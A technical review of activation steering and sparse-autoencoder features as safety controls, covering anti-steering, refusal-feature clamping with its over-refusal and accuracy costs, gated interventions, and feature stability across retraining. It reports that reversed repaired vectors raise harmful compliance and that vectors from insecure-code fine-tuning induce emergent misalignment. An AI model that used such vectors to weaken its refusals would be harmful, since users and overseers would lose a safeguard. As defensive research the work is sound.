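Steering only the prompt tokens did much less damage. On school arithmetic problems, steering every token cut accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points, compared with 18 to 29 points for prompt-only vectors. But when an instruction told the model to leave the target concept out, the vectors that resisted it best acted on every token at full strength. In prompts of around 1,000 tokens, prompt-only vectors also brought out the concept less well than every-token vectors on the two Gemma-2 models, though they did better on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Some users will try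 to defeat a safety control, so steering every token may be worth the lost accuracy.

Bao and colleagues warn that a vector made to be applied at every token can't simply be reused on the prompt alone, because the best directions for the two cases differ. They worked with trained vectors, so a builder would have to test whether a dictionary feature works at all when applied to only a few prompt tokens.

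Steering can also be applied only while the model writes its answer, which leaves its processing of the prompt unchanged. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adopted this method after a search over settings, and Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) use it throughout *Where Steering Signals Come From*.

### Failures on Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat Anthropic's demonstrations on an open model, then varied the feature, the layer, the strength and the context. Each of the 32 dictionaries has about 32,000 features. They easily reproduced the basic effect. When they steered with a coffee feature from layer 18 at a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

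Other cases went less well:

| Feature's label | Coefficient | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tennis | 1 | The favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis | 2 | The favourite sport became tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | The favourite drink became coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 | The favourite drink became hot tea, with coffee mentioned later |
| Effects of coffee on health | 8 | The grammar began to break down |
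| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | The example of a bird was an American robin each time |
| References to coffee (layer 29) | −20 | A text about a funeral avoided the word "coffin" |

The last feature turned out to respond to the letters "coff". Two features in other layers had the identical label, "references to coffee", but activated on different words and had different effects when used for steering. A feature labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. A clamp's push depends on the feature's activation on each token, so this sensitivity to context makes the size of the push vary with the phrasing.

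The tennis result resembles the pattern in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, where competing tokens peak before the target does, but in the coffee result, tea appeared only after coffee was already dominant. Either result could be partly due to chance, because the model sampled its words at random and the tables show one continuation per setting.

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that these are examples, not failure rates. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern if people want to use the method for safety. That seems right, but a builder can't learn from these examples how often a well-chosen feature would fail. Louapre also had trouble steering Llama 3.1 8B, as did Jørgensen and Hansen, so some of the fragility may be specific to this model or its dictionaries.

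### Why an average effect misleads

The best per-prompt figures come from ordinary steering vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested a difference of means on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, with Llama-2-7B-Chat. For every prompt they compared two answers, one that shows the behaviour (y⁺) and one that doesn't (y⁻):

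m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The effect of steering on a prompt is m with steering minus m without it, and a prompt is anti-steered if that difference is negative.

They built the vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether the text included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer. Vectors from all seven types had a positive effect on average, and no type was clearly better than the others. But the effect varied widely between prompts, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of them, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

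A small example shows how a mean can hide this. Suppose a builder steers towards refusal and tests the control on 100 requests for scam emails. On 65 of them, m rises by 2, and on the other 35 it falls by 1. The mean effect is

(65 × 2 − 35 × 1) / 100 = +0.95

which looks like a success. Now take one of the 35 prompts, with m = 0.5 before steering. If refusing and complying are the only two options, the model refuses with a probability of 62%. After steering, m is −0.5 and the probability is 38%. A different control that raised m by 0.5 on every prompt would have about half the mean effect and no anti-steered prompts, and for a safety purpose it would probably be the better one.

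Increasing the strength doesn't necessarily help. If the effects are roughly proportional to α, doubling it turns +2 into +4 and −1 into −2. The mean doubles, but the same 35 prompts go the wrong way, by twice as much. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts barely responded at standard strengths. A strength of 8 moved nearly all of them, but the answers were often incoherent or off-topic, as one would expect if the output is becoming independent of the prompt.

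### Predicting which behaviours steer reliably

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict both a larger effect and fewer anti-steered prompts. One is directional agreement. Each pair of training examples gives a difference between two activation vectors, and steering works better when these differences point in similar directions. The other is how well the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the steering vector. They project all the activations onto that line and compute

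d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

so d′ is high when the two groups are far apart compared with their spread. On behaviours that steered badly, the groups overlapped. The likely reason is that the model doesn't represent such a behaviour as one consistent direction, in which case no choice of strength will fix the problem.

More training data is unlikely to fix it either. Braun (2026) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis on the same experiments, that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector on most datasets, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to a vector from 500 pairs. Better-chosen activations may help more. Ye and colleagues got an average success rate of 48% using activations from the end of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, just before the model answers, compared with 20% when they averaged activations over the text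 of an answer that already shows the behaviour. Both figures use the best layer and strength for each source, so a fixed setting would do worse.

Both predictors take little compute and can be calculated before any steering. For a dictionary feature, the builder could replace the steering vector with the feature's decoder direction and use the same contrast sets. None of these studies tested that version, and Braun's results come from one model, released in 2023, answering multiple-choice questions at mostly one strength. Those results are a good reason to count reversals, but the one-third figure may not hold for a current model or a dictionary feature.

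### Sharp and flat directions

Azizi and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for anti-steering. They define a loss L(v), which is low when steering with v makes the model likely to begin its answer with a chosen target word, such as "I" for a refusal that starts "I can't". The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector:

H = ∇²L(v)

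It describes how the loss curves as v changes. Along a few directions, which they call sharp, the curvature is large and a small change in v can have a big effect, while the same change along flat directions has hardly any effect. The sharp directions are mostly those that the later layers amplify, and this amplification varies from one prompt to the next.

The team tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four tasks: positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful replies and refusal. They used three layers per model, for a total of 36 conditions. In each condition, they took an ordinary difference of means, kept only the part along the 15 sharpest directions, and scaled it up to full length. Steering with that vector gave anti-steer rates of 53% to 100%. On refusal with Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 100% at all three layers.

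The sharp part makes up only about 1% to 5% of the original vector's squared norm. At 4%, the sharp part is 0.2 times as long as the whole vector, and removing it leaves a vector that is 0.98 times as long as the original and points in almost the same direction.

The anti-steer rates look less striking next to the controls. Random directions had rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and the sharp vector's rate was no higher than 86% in 19 of the 36 conditions. Flat directions did better than random ones in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. Their rate fell to 0% in one case, but even at their best layers it was at least 50% in six of the twelve. The counting method may inflate all of these figures. As the paper defines the measure, a prompt counts as anti-steered when the steered model prefers the opposite word to the target word, whatever it preferred before. A vector could therefore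 shift the model toward the target word, but not far enough to change its preference, and the prompt would still count as anti-steered.

### Is there a usable repair?

The proposed repair is to subtract the sharp part from the steering vector and keep the rest. With P the projection onto the sharp directions,

v′ = v − Pv

The computation takes under two minutes per layer on one graphics processor and adds no cost when the model runs. In generated text, the repaired vector scored better than the original in all 25 conditions tested. The refusal results are the most relevant to a safety control:

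| Model | Refusal rate unsteered | Original vector | Repaired vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The original vector was supposed to strengthen refusal but weakened it. Reversing its sign helped only partly. At one layer of the Qwen model, the refusal rate was 68% with the reversed vector and 98% with the repaired one.

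I would treat this as a promising repair that a builder can easily try, but not as a cure for anti-steering. It improves average scores and overall rates but barely changes the results for single tokens, where the team counted anti-steering. Beating the original vector also means little when that vector does harm. In one honesty test, the best version of the repair only brought Llama back to its unsteered score, and removing 25 directions instead of 5 did worse than no repair. The Hessian comes from 12 prompts at a strength of 1, while the generation tests used strengths of 3 and 5. Azizi and colleagues also leave open whether the sharp directions stay the same for other kinds of prompts.

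They expect the method to work for dictionary features too, but they tested it only on differences of means and one other refusal direction. A repaired feature would also no longer be exactly the one the builder chose. The repair improves control in both directions, including towards harmful behavior. When the sign was reversed to make the models comply with harmful requests, Qwen complied at least partly with 80% of them under the repaired vector, compared with 68% under the original.

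### Counting prompt by prompt

A builder should run every test prompt with and without steering and compare the two answers. Suppose the unsteered model refuses 150 of 200 requests for scam emails and the steered model refuses 170. The refusal rate has risen from 75% to 85%, but steering may have added 20 refusals and lost none, or added 45 and lost 25. In the second case, the steered model writes 25 scam emails that the unsteered model refused to write. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so the builder has to report lost refusals separately.

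Some answers will change by chance when the model samples its words. Running each prompt several times in both conditions helps distinguish these changes from the effects of steering. Comparing two unsteered runs shows how many answers change without steering. The difference m also shows which prompts have moved the wrong way, but not far enough to change the answer.

The builder should choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and count failures on another, because the best of many settings will look better than it is on the prompts used to pick it. It also makes sense to report reversals separately for each kind of request. The share of prompts reversed ranged from 3% to 50% across Braun and colleagues' datasets, and an overall figure of a third would have hidden the behaviours where steering moved about half the prompts the wrong way.

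## Measuring what else the intervention changes

Counting lost refusals measures the effect of steering only on the requests that the control is meant for. Steering can also make other answers less accurate, cause refusals of harmless requests, or weaken a different safeguard. A test that uses only scam requests would not detect these effects.

### Anthropic's test on social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure such side effects. It appeared five months after Golden Gate Claude and used the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. From a dictionary of 34 million features, the team picked 29 with labels about social bias or political views. They added each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and ran every test on it, including tests on subjects its label did not mention.

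Two of the tests measured ability. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and PubMedQA is a set of questions about medical research. For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA gave similar results.

The other tests measured nine kinds of social bias, using the BBQ benchmark, and which answers the model chose on abortion and immigration. The features' labels poorly predicted the effects of steering, even at strengths that preserved the model's ability. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, but it raised the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-immigration answers about 22 percentage points more often, while a feature about immigration changed that rate by only 4 points.

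Some features behaved more as intended. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. In a small comparison, Anthropic found that prompts had off-target effects similar to those from steering features. The link between abortion and immigration may therefore come partly from the model's own associations, and if so, a better feature would not remove it.

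All of these tests were multiple choice, and the team sampled only ten answers per question, so small changes could have gone unnoticed. The safe range from −5 to 5 may also be too wide, because a model can still do fairly well on multiple-choice questions at strengths where it can no longer solve arithmetic problems, as the refusal results below show.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues tested a feature on a safety task. They steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training, using a dictionary of 24,576 features for its sixth layer.

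To find the feature, the team asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. In the refusal, 52 features were active on at least two tokens. They clamped each one to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised as role play or research. Feature 22373 raised refusals the most. The 250 prompts came from the same test set as the main results, which may make the safety gains look slightly better than they are.

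| Measure | Unsteered | Safety prompt | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
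| Accuracy on GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems. In Crescendo, another language model plays the attacker and has up to ten turns to lead the conversation from an innocent question to a harmful one.

The single-turn gains are large, but the multi-turn figures are less certain. O'Brien and colleagues report multi-turn results twice for what appears to be the same safety prompt. Attacks succeeded in 29% of conversations in one report and 71% in the other, although the single-turn figures are identical. They see this as a sign of how difficult it is to use a language model as the judge. The 42-point gap is larger than the whole improvement from steering.

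At a clamp of 12, the model refused about two thirds of Wild Guard's harmless requests. The team found no refusals on the benchmarks, but the model gave more wrong answers. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than before. Its accuracy on high-school world history fell from 81% to 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

### What causes the loss?

O'Brien and colleagues ran several variations that help separate the possible causes of the accuracy loss. The dictionary's reconstruction error is not the main cause, since using the reconstruction without a clamp lowered accuracy by only 2 points on MMLU and raised it by 3 on GSM8K. They also write that their main experiments added the error back, although an appendix describes this step as optional.

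Clamping another refusal feature, number 20528, did less damage. At a clamp of 12, the model refused 79.1% of unsafe requests and 19.5% of safe ones, and still solved 76.9% of the arithmetic problems. But its MMLU accuracy was 57.5%, slightly worse than with Feature 22373 at a clamp of 10, which also produced more refusals of unsafe requests. Features unrelated to refusal can cause damage too. Clamping a philosophy feature reduced benchmark scores, in some cases by more, and led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

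**The strength.** The clearest evidence comes from a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, number 28305:

| Clamp | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

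Going from 2 to 3 raised refusals by 6 points and lowered the arithmetic score by 70 points, but lowered the MMLU score by only 10. Arithmetic probably fell further because an answer takes many tokens, and a mistake at any of them can make it wrong. If each of 50 tokens has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, about 61% of answers will still be correct, but at 5% only 8% will be.

Clamping a second Llama feature, number 22992, was supposed to increase refusals. At a clamp of 3, it raised refusals on Wild Guard from 60% to 81% but lowered refusals of the blunter unsafe requests in XSTest from 96% to 88.5%.

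The team also tried clamping Feature 22373 to 12 only when a classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9% of unsafe requests and 9.1% of safe ones, and scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K. This removed most of the benchmark loss from clamping on every request, which is unsurprising because benchmark questions are harmless and the classifier should not flag them.

The classifier came from the team that built Wild Guard and also judged the refusals, so it may do worse on real traffic. An operator who fully trusted such a classifier could return a fixed refusal instead of steering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering for borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure.

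Using the feature's own activation to identify unsafe requests did not work. When the team multiplied that activation by 500 instead of clamping it, MMLU accuracy dropped to 1.8%. The feature must be weakly active on ordinary exam questions too, so the multiplication also amplifies it there.

### Later ways to reduce the cost

One way to limit side effects is to clamp more than one feature at gentler settings. By clamping Features 22373 and 20528 to 4, O'Brien and colleagues cut the success rate of one automated attack from 54% to 13%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2. However, that attack had been optimised against the unsteered model. A different attack, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded 87% of the time when only Feature 22373 was clamped to 4.

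Another option is to steer fewer tokens. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* compares steering at every token with steering only at the last token of the prompt. When steering at every token, the older methods at their best settings made the model answer MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses. The paper's own method, which chooses features differently, kept most of the model's ability in the same test.

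The largest reduction comes from Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, who combine two interventions with a gate. For each harmful prompt, their method works as follows:

1. The unsteered model writes the beginning of an answer.
2. A gradient calculation ranks features by how much they support that answer, and the method sets the top ones to zero.
3. The method adds a fixed set of refusal features at the first few tokens of a new answer.

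The gate controls whether the intervention runs. It averages the activations of the dictionary features over the prompt and measures how closely the result matches the typical difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

Ding and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with 900 plausibly disguised harmful requests. They sorted the answers into four groups: harmful, explicit refusal, safe without a refusal, and collapsed (broken text). The table omits the answers that were safe without a refusal. Its last column gives the collateral effect, which measures unintended changes to answers outside the safety target.

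| Method | Harmful | Refusals | Collapsed | MMLU-Pro | Collateral effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' method, adapted | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 6.2% |
| REINS, always on | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| REINS with the gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

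The third row shows why a builder shouldn't count every harmless answer as a success. Harmful answers fell by 25 points, but refusals fell slightly too, and much of the apparent gain came from broken text.

The gate removed nearly all of the measured side effects and lost almost none of the safety benefit. This is strong evidence that a control doesn't have to damage harmless requests if something can recognise the harmful ones. However, the result comes from small models without instruction tuning, which rarely refused anything to begin with, and the team had revised its test prompts until this particular model complied with most of them. The method is also slower, because each steered request must first run without steering.

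### Predicting side effects before steering

All of these tests measure damage after steering, which takes a lot of computing when there are thousands of candidate features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Evan Duan, 2026) tests whether a feature's properties can predict its side effects before steering. The study covers 300 features in each of four combinations of model and dictionary (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B).

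Duan added each feature's decoder direction once, at a strength of 1, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some activated it weakly or not at all, and some were random. For each passage i, Duan recorded the change in the model's logits, Δℓᵢ, and the changes in feature activations in a later layer.

**Stability** measures whether the feature has the same kind of effect in different passages. With m as the average of all the Δℓᵢ, it is

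S = average of |cos(Δℓᵢ, m)|

A value of 1 means that all the effects lie along one line. The score uses an absolute value, so reversals don't lower it. Suppose steering pushes the logits in one direction on 65% of passages and in exactly the opposite direction, by the same amount, on the other 35%. S would still be 1. Duan also computed a signed version without the absolute value, which in this example would be 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The main screening test used the absolute version, but a builder of a safety control needs the signed one, because anti-steering lowers it.

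**Collateral spread** measures how much else moves. Let C be the average number of later features, out of a fixed panel of frequently active ones, whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Let E be the average length of Δℓᵢ. The main measure is

collateral per effect = C / (E + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Without this division, a feature could look clean just because it does almost nothing.

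### The predictors

Duan used four groups of predictors, all of which a builder can compute without steering:

- **Geometry:** the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, the angle between them, and crowding, which is the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder direction and its nearest neighbours.
- **Activation:** how often and how strongly the feature is active.
- **Co-activation:** which other features tend to be active at the same time.
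- **Direct effect on the logits:** the size and spread of the token scores that the logit lens gives for the decoder direction.

The gradient estimate that Guo and colleagues use to choose features also suggests why these might work. Applied to φⱼ, the activation of later feature j, it gives the effect of adding αd as about

Δφⱼ ≈ α ∇φⱼ · d

Steering along a direction that overlaps with many of the gradients ∇φⱼ will therefore change many later features, and directions in crowded parts of the dictionary are more likely to have this effect. Khan and colleagues found that crowded refusal features need less steering strength, so at least in some models, the features that are easiest to steer may also disturb other features the most.

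A regression on these predictors, excluding activation strength, ranked features better than simple baselines did in all four settings. Its rank correlation between predicted and actual values, averaged over eight measures of stability and side effects, exceeded that of activation frequency alone by 0.39 on GPT-2, 0.42 on Pythia, 0.19 on Gemma and 0.45 on Llama.

### The held-out test

Duan then tested whether the predictions help with choosing features. For each model, a regression learned from some of the 300 features to predict the score

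Q = Z(S) − Z(log(1 + collateral per effect))

where Z expresses a value as its distance from the average in standard deviations. Duan used the regression to rank the other features, took 25 to 32 from the top ("clean") and as many from the bottom ("messy"), and steered with both groups on new passages. The groups had similar predicted effect sizes. In the table, an asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests.

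| Model | Best single predictor (rank correlation) | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral per effect, clean / messy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2-small | Crowding (0.47) | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on logits (0.39) | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.682 / 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Encoder length (0.35) | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct effect on logits (0.46) | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281* |

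Refitting the procedure on each model gave some benefit every time, but the best predictor differed between models. Crowding was the most useful predictor on GPT-2, for example, while geometry alone hardly predicted the number of disturbed features on Pythia. The kind of benefit also differed, and only GPT-2 improved on both measures. A builder can therefore reuse the method on a new model, but not a rule such as "avoid crowded features". Refitting requires steering with a few hundred features first, so the method saves work only on the thousands that remain.

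The benefit is also modest. Clean features had 26% less collateral per effect than messy ones on Llama, but only 4% less on Gemma. For a builder who would otherwise pick features at random, the relevant comparison is with random features rather than messy ones. On Gemma, clean features had almost no advantage over random ones (0.433 against 0.434).

A larger problem is that the test used very gentle steering. When Duan doubled the strength on GPT-2, clean features were still more stable, but they no longer caused significantly less collateral change. O'Brien and colleagues, who clamped features at every token, found that Phi-3 Mini's answers mostly began to change at values above 10. The scales differ between models, but enforcing refusals will probably require steering well beyond the range in which Duan tested the screen. For now, it makes sense to use the screen to decide which candidates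 to test first.

### From 32,000 to 128,000 features

Anthropic suggested that larger dictionaries might allow more precise steering because their features are narrower, as did O'Brien and colleagues. Duan repeated the Llama experiment with dictionaries of about 128,000 features instead of 32,000, keeping the model, layers and text the same.

The properties still predicted side effects. Their gain over activation frequency fell only from 0.45 to 0.42, though their gain over activation strength fell further, from 0.39 to 0.27. In the held-out test, clean features still scored better on both main measures, at 0.260 against 0.222 for stability and 0.248 against 0.293 for collateral. But these differences were no longer significant and, with 25 features per group, could be due to chance. Selecting features with a regression on the direct effect on the logits alone did yield more stable features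 (0.258 against 0.210), but it didn't reduce collateral.

A builder who changes the dictionary's size should therefore refit the screen and check it on held-out features. It isn't clear from the experiment whether the larger dictionary steers more cleanly overall, because Duan replaced both the steering dictionary and the later one. The two collateral figures therefore count changes in different sets of features.

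Khan and colleagues compare more directly how easily features from dictionaries of different sizes steer the model, but they do not compare side effects. In one Gemma-2-2B layer, 12% of refusal features from a dictionary of 16,000 had no sufficient effect, compared with 11% from a dictionary of 65,000. The remaining features needed the same average steering strength in both dictionaries.

### A vector that brings broad misbehaviour with it

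Some side effects come from the data used to build a steering vector. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a vector can transfer this behaviour to a model that was not fine-tuned this way.

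Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the difference between their activations to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model made it give coherent harmful answers to 23% of the requests in one safety benchmark and 35% in another, up from 0% on both. The fine-tuned model did so for 20% and 29%. Five other models showed the same pattern. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code did not have a comparable effect, so the danger comes from the vector's source rather than from steering itself.

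Cao and colleagues did not test dictionary features, but they cite earlier studies in which dictionary features and even random vectors weakened refusal. They also cite a study in which vectors for producing a fixed output format made jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safeguards) more successful. An operator should therefore test a vector on harmful requests even if its purpose is unrelated to safety.

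Their results give another reason to count broken text separately. In a test of different strengths, the share of coherent harmful answers rose to 37% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5. It fell because only 4 of the model's 313 answers at that strength were coherent, not because the model had become safe again.

### A compact test set

These findings suggest a test set that a small team could run on any control:

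| What to measure | Inputs | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Multiple-choice questions, multi-step problems and the service's own tasks | No steering |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Harmless versions of the target requests | No steering, and a safety prompt |
| Broken or off-topic text | All answers in the other tests, and some long open-ended ones | No steering |
| Other safety behaviour | Other kinds of harmful request, both blunt and disguised, and questions about social bias | No steering, and random features |
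| Answers changed overall | A sample of ordinary traffic | A second unsteered run |

The harmless versions should closely resemble the real targets. Ding and colleagues pair a request to launder money through a film's crowdfunding campaign with a request for help marketing such a campaign. For the scam control, the harmless versions could be honest marketing emails.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two options for the random comparison, one using the same number of randomly chosen dictionary features and the other using random vectors in the activation space.

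The builder should run the whole set at the planned strength and one step above it. In the Llama table, arithmetic accuracy was 61% at a clamp of 2.5 and 7% at 3, so a setting that passes may be very close to one that fails badly.

Small losses are easier to detect when the builder runs the model with and without steering on the same questions and compares the answers one by one. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, steering turns 30 correct answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into correct ones. Accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. If the builder had used a separate set of 1,000 questions for each version, with accuracy around 70%, the margin would be about 4 points, and the same loss could easily be due to chance.

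## Finding the feature again after the dictionary is retrained

A team may retrain the dictionary to get more features, fewer dead ones or a better dictionary type, without changing the model. A control that keeps its saved direction and encoder still works as tested, but the team may want labels, monitoring and steering to all use the new dictionary. It then has to look for the scam-email feature among thousands of new ones, which may not include it.

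### Matching features

Because retraining renumbers the features, researchers match them by decoder direction. The cosine similarity of an old direction d and a new direction d′ is

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's activation vector, it typically differs from 0 by about 0.03.

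The best match for an old feature is the new feature with the highest cosine similarity to it. Several old features can have the same best match. To give each old feature a different match, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine similarity.

Suppose an old dictionary has feature A for scam emails and feature B for phishing links, with directions at 0° and 30° in a plane. The new dictionary has P at 10° and Q at 80°. The cosines are:

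| | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.64 |

P is the best match for both A and B. The one-to-one assignment pairs A with P and B with Q because those cosines sum to about 1.6, compared with 1.1 for the reverse pairing. With a threshold of 0.7, B counts as found under the best match but lost under the assignment. The best match is more useful for steering here, since P is close to B. But an operator who used to add both A and B, and now replaces each with its best match, would add P twice.

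On real dictionaries, best matching and one-to-one assignment nearly always agree. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets of matched features overlapped by 98%. Best matching also takes much less computation. The research group EleutherAI reports in a blog post that one-to-one assignment for 131,000 features took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory.

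The usual threshold of 0.7 comes from the same post. The post matched features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and chose 0.7 because it excluded over 99% of the features for which the two matchings disagreed. The threshold is therefore reasonable for counting matched features, but loose for deciding whether a new feature can replace the old one in a control. If the new direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the old one, steering 10 units along it moves the activations 7 units along the old direction and 7.1 units at right angles to it. At a cosine of 0.95, the sideways movement is 3.1 units.

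### How much two training runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder assignments both paired it with the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Dictionaries of 131,000 features for one component of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42%, though EleutherAI's post gives 53% for what appears to be the same set-up. Training more dictionaries slowly increased the number of features with a match. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

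Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't show that a feature will reappear after retraining. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The feature it was matched with in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

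Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active per token, and rose with longer training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports less matching in larger dictionaries, with 92% of features matching across seeds in dictionaries of 512 features, 87% at 4,096 and 55% at 32,768. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a dictionary of 15 features reached 93%. A team that moves to a larger dictionary to get narrower features should expect a smaller share of them to reappear after the next retraining.

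Standard quality scores don't show how many features have a counterpart in another dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The 50-million-token dictionaries came close to the reference in reconstruction and on several other tests. But for one dictionary type on Gemma-2-2B, only 29% of features at 50 million tokens had a counterpart in the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule, and only 2% did at 5 million. With another dictionary type, the encoder and decoder assignments both matched a feature for medical topics such as cancer with one for mathematical expressions and code, though the cosines were only moderate.

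Studies disagree about which dictionary type is the most reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU dictionaries, which penalise activation, than between TopK dictionaries, which keep only the k strongest features on each token. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where matched features in TopK dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. They picked the most consistent settings for each type and reported average similarity, whereas Paulo and Belrose reported the share of features above a similarity threshold. Differing numbers of dead features may also explain part of the conflict.

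### Features that nearly always return

Two runs can show that a feature is missing from one dictionary, but not how often it would be missing from others. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than those in live services today. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and only the starting weights differed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The share of dictionaries with a match estimates the chance that the feature reappears after retraining.

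On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% must therefore have reappeared in roughly 60% of them on average.

The same study compared dictionary types with similar numbers of active features:

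| Dictionary type | Active features per token | FVU | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with activation penalty | 62 | 16.7% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 12.4% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 11.6% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
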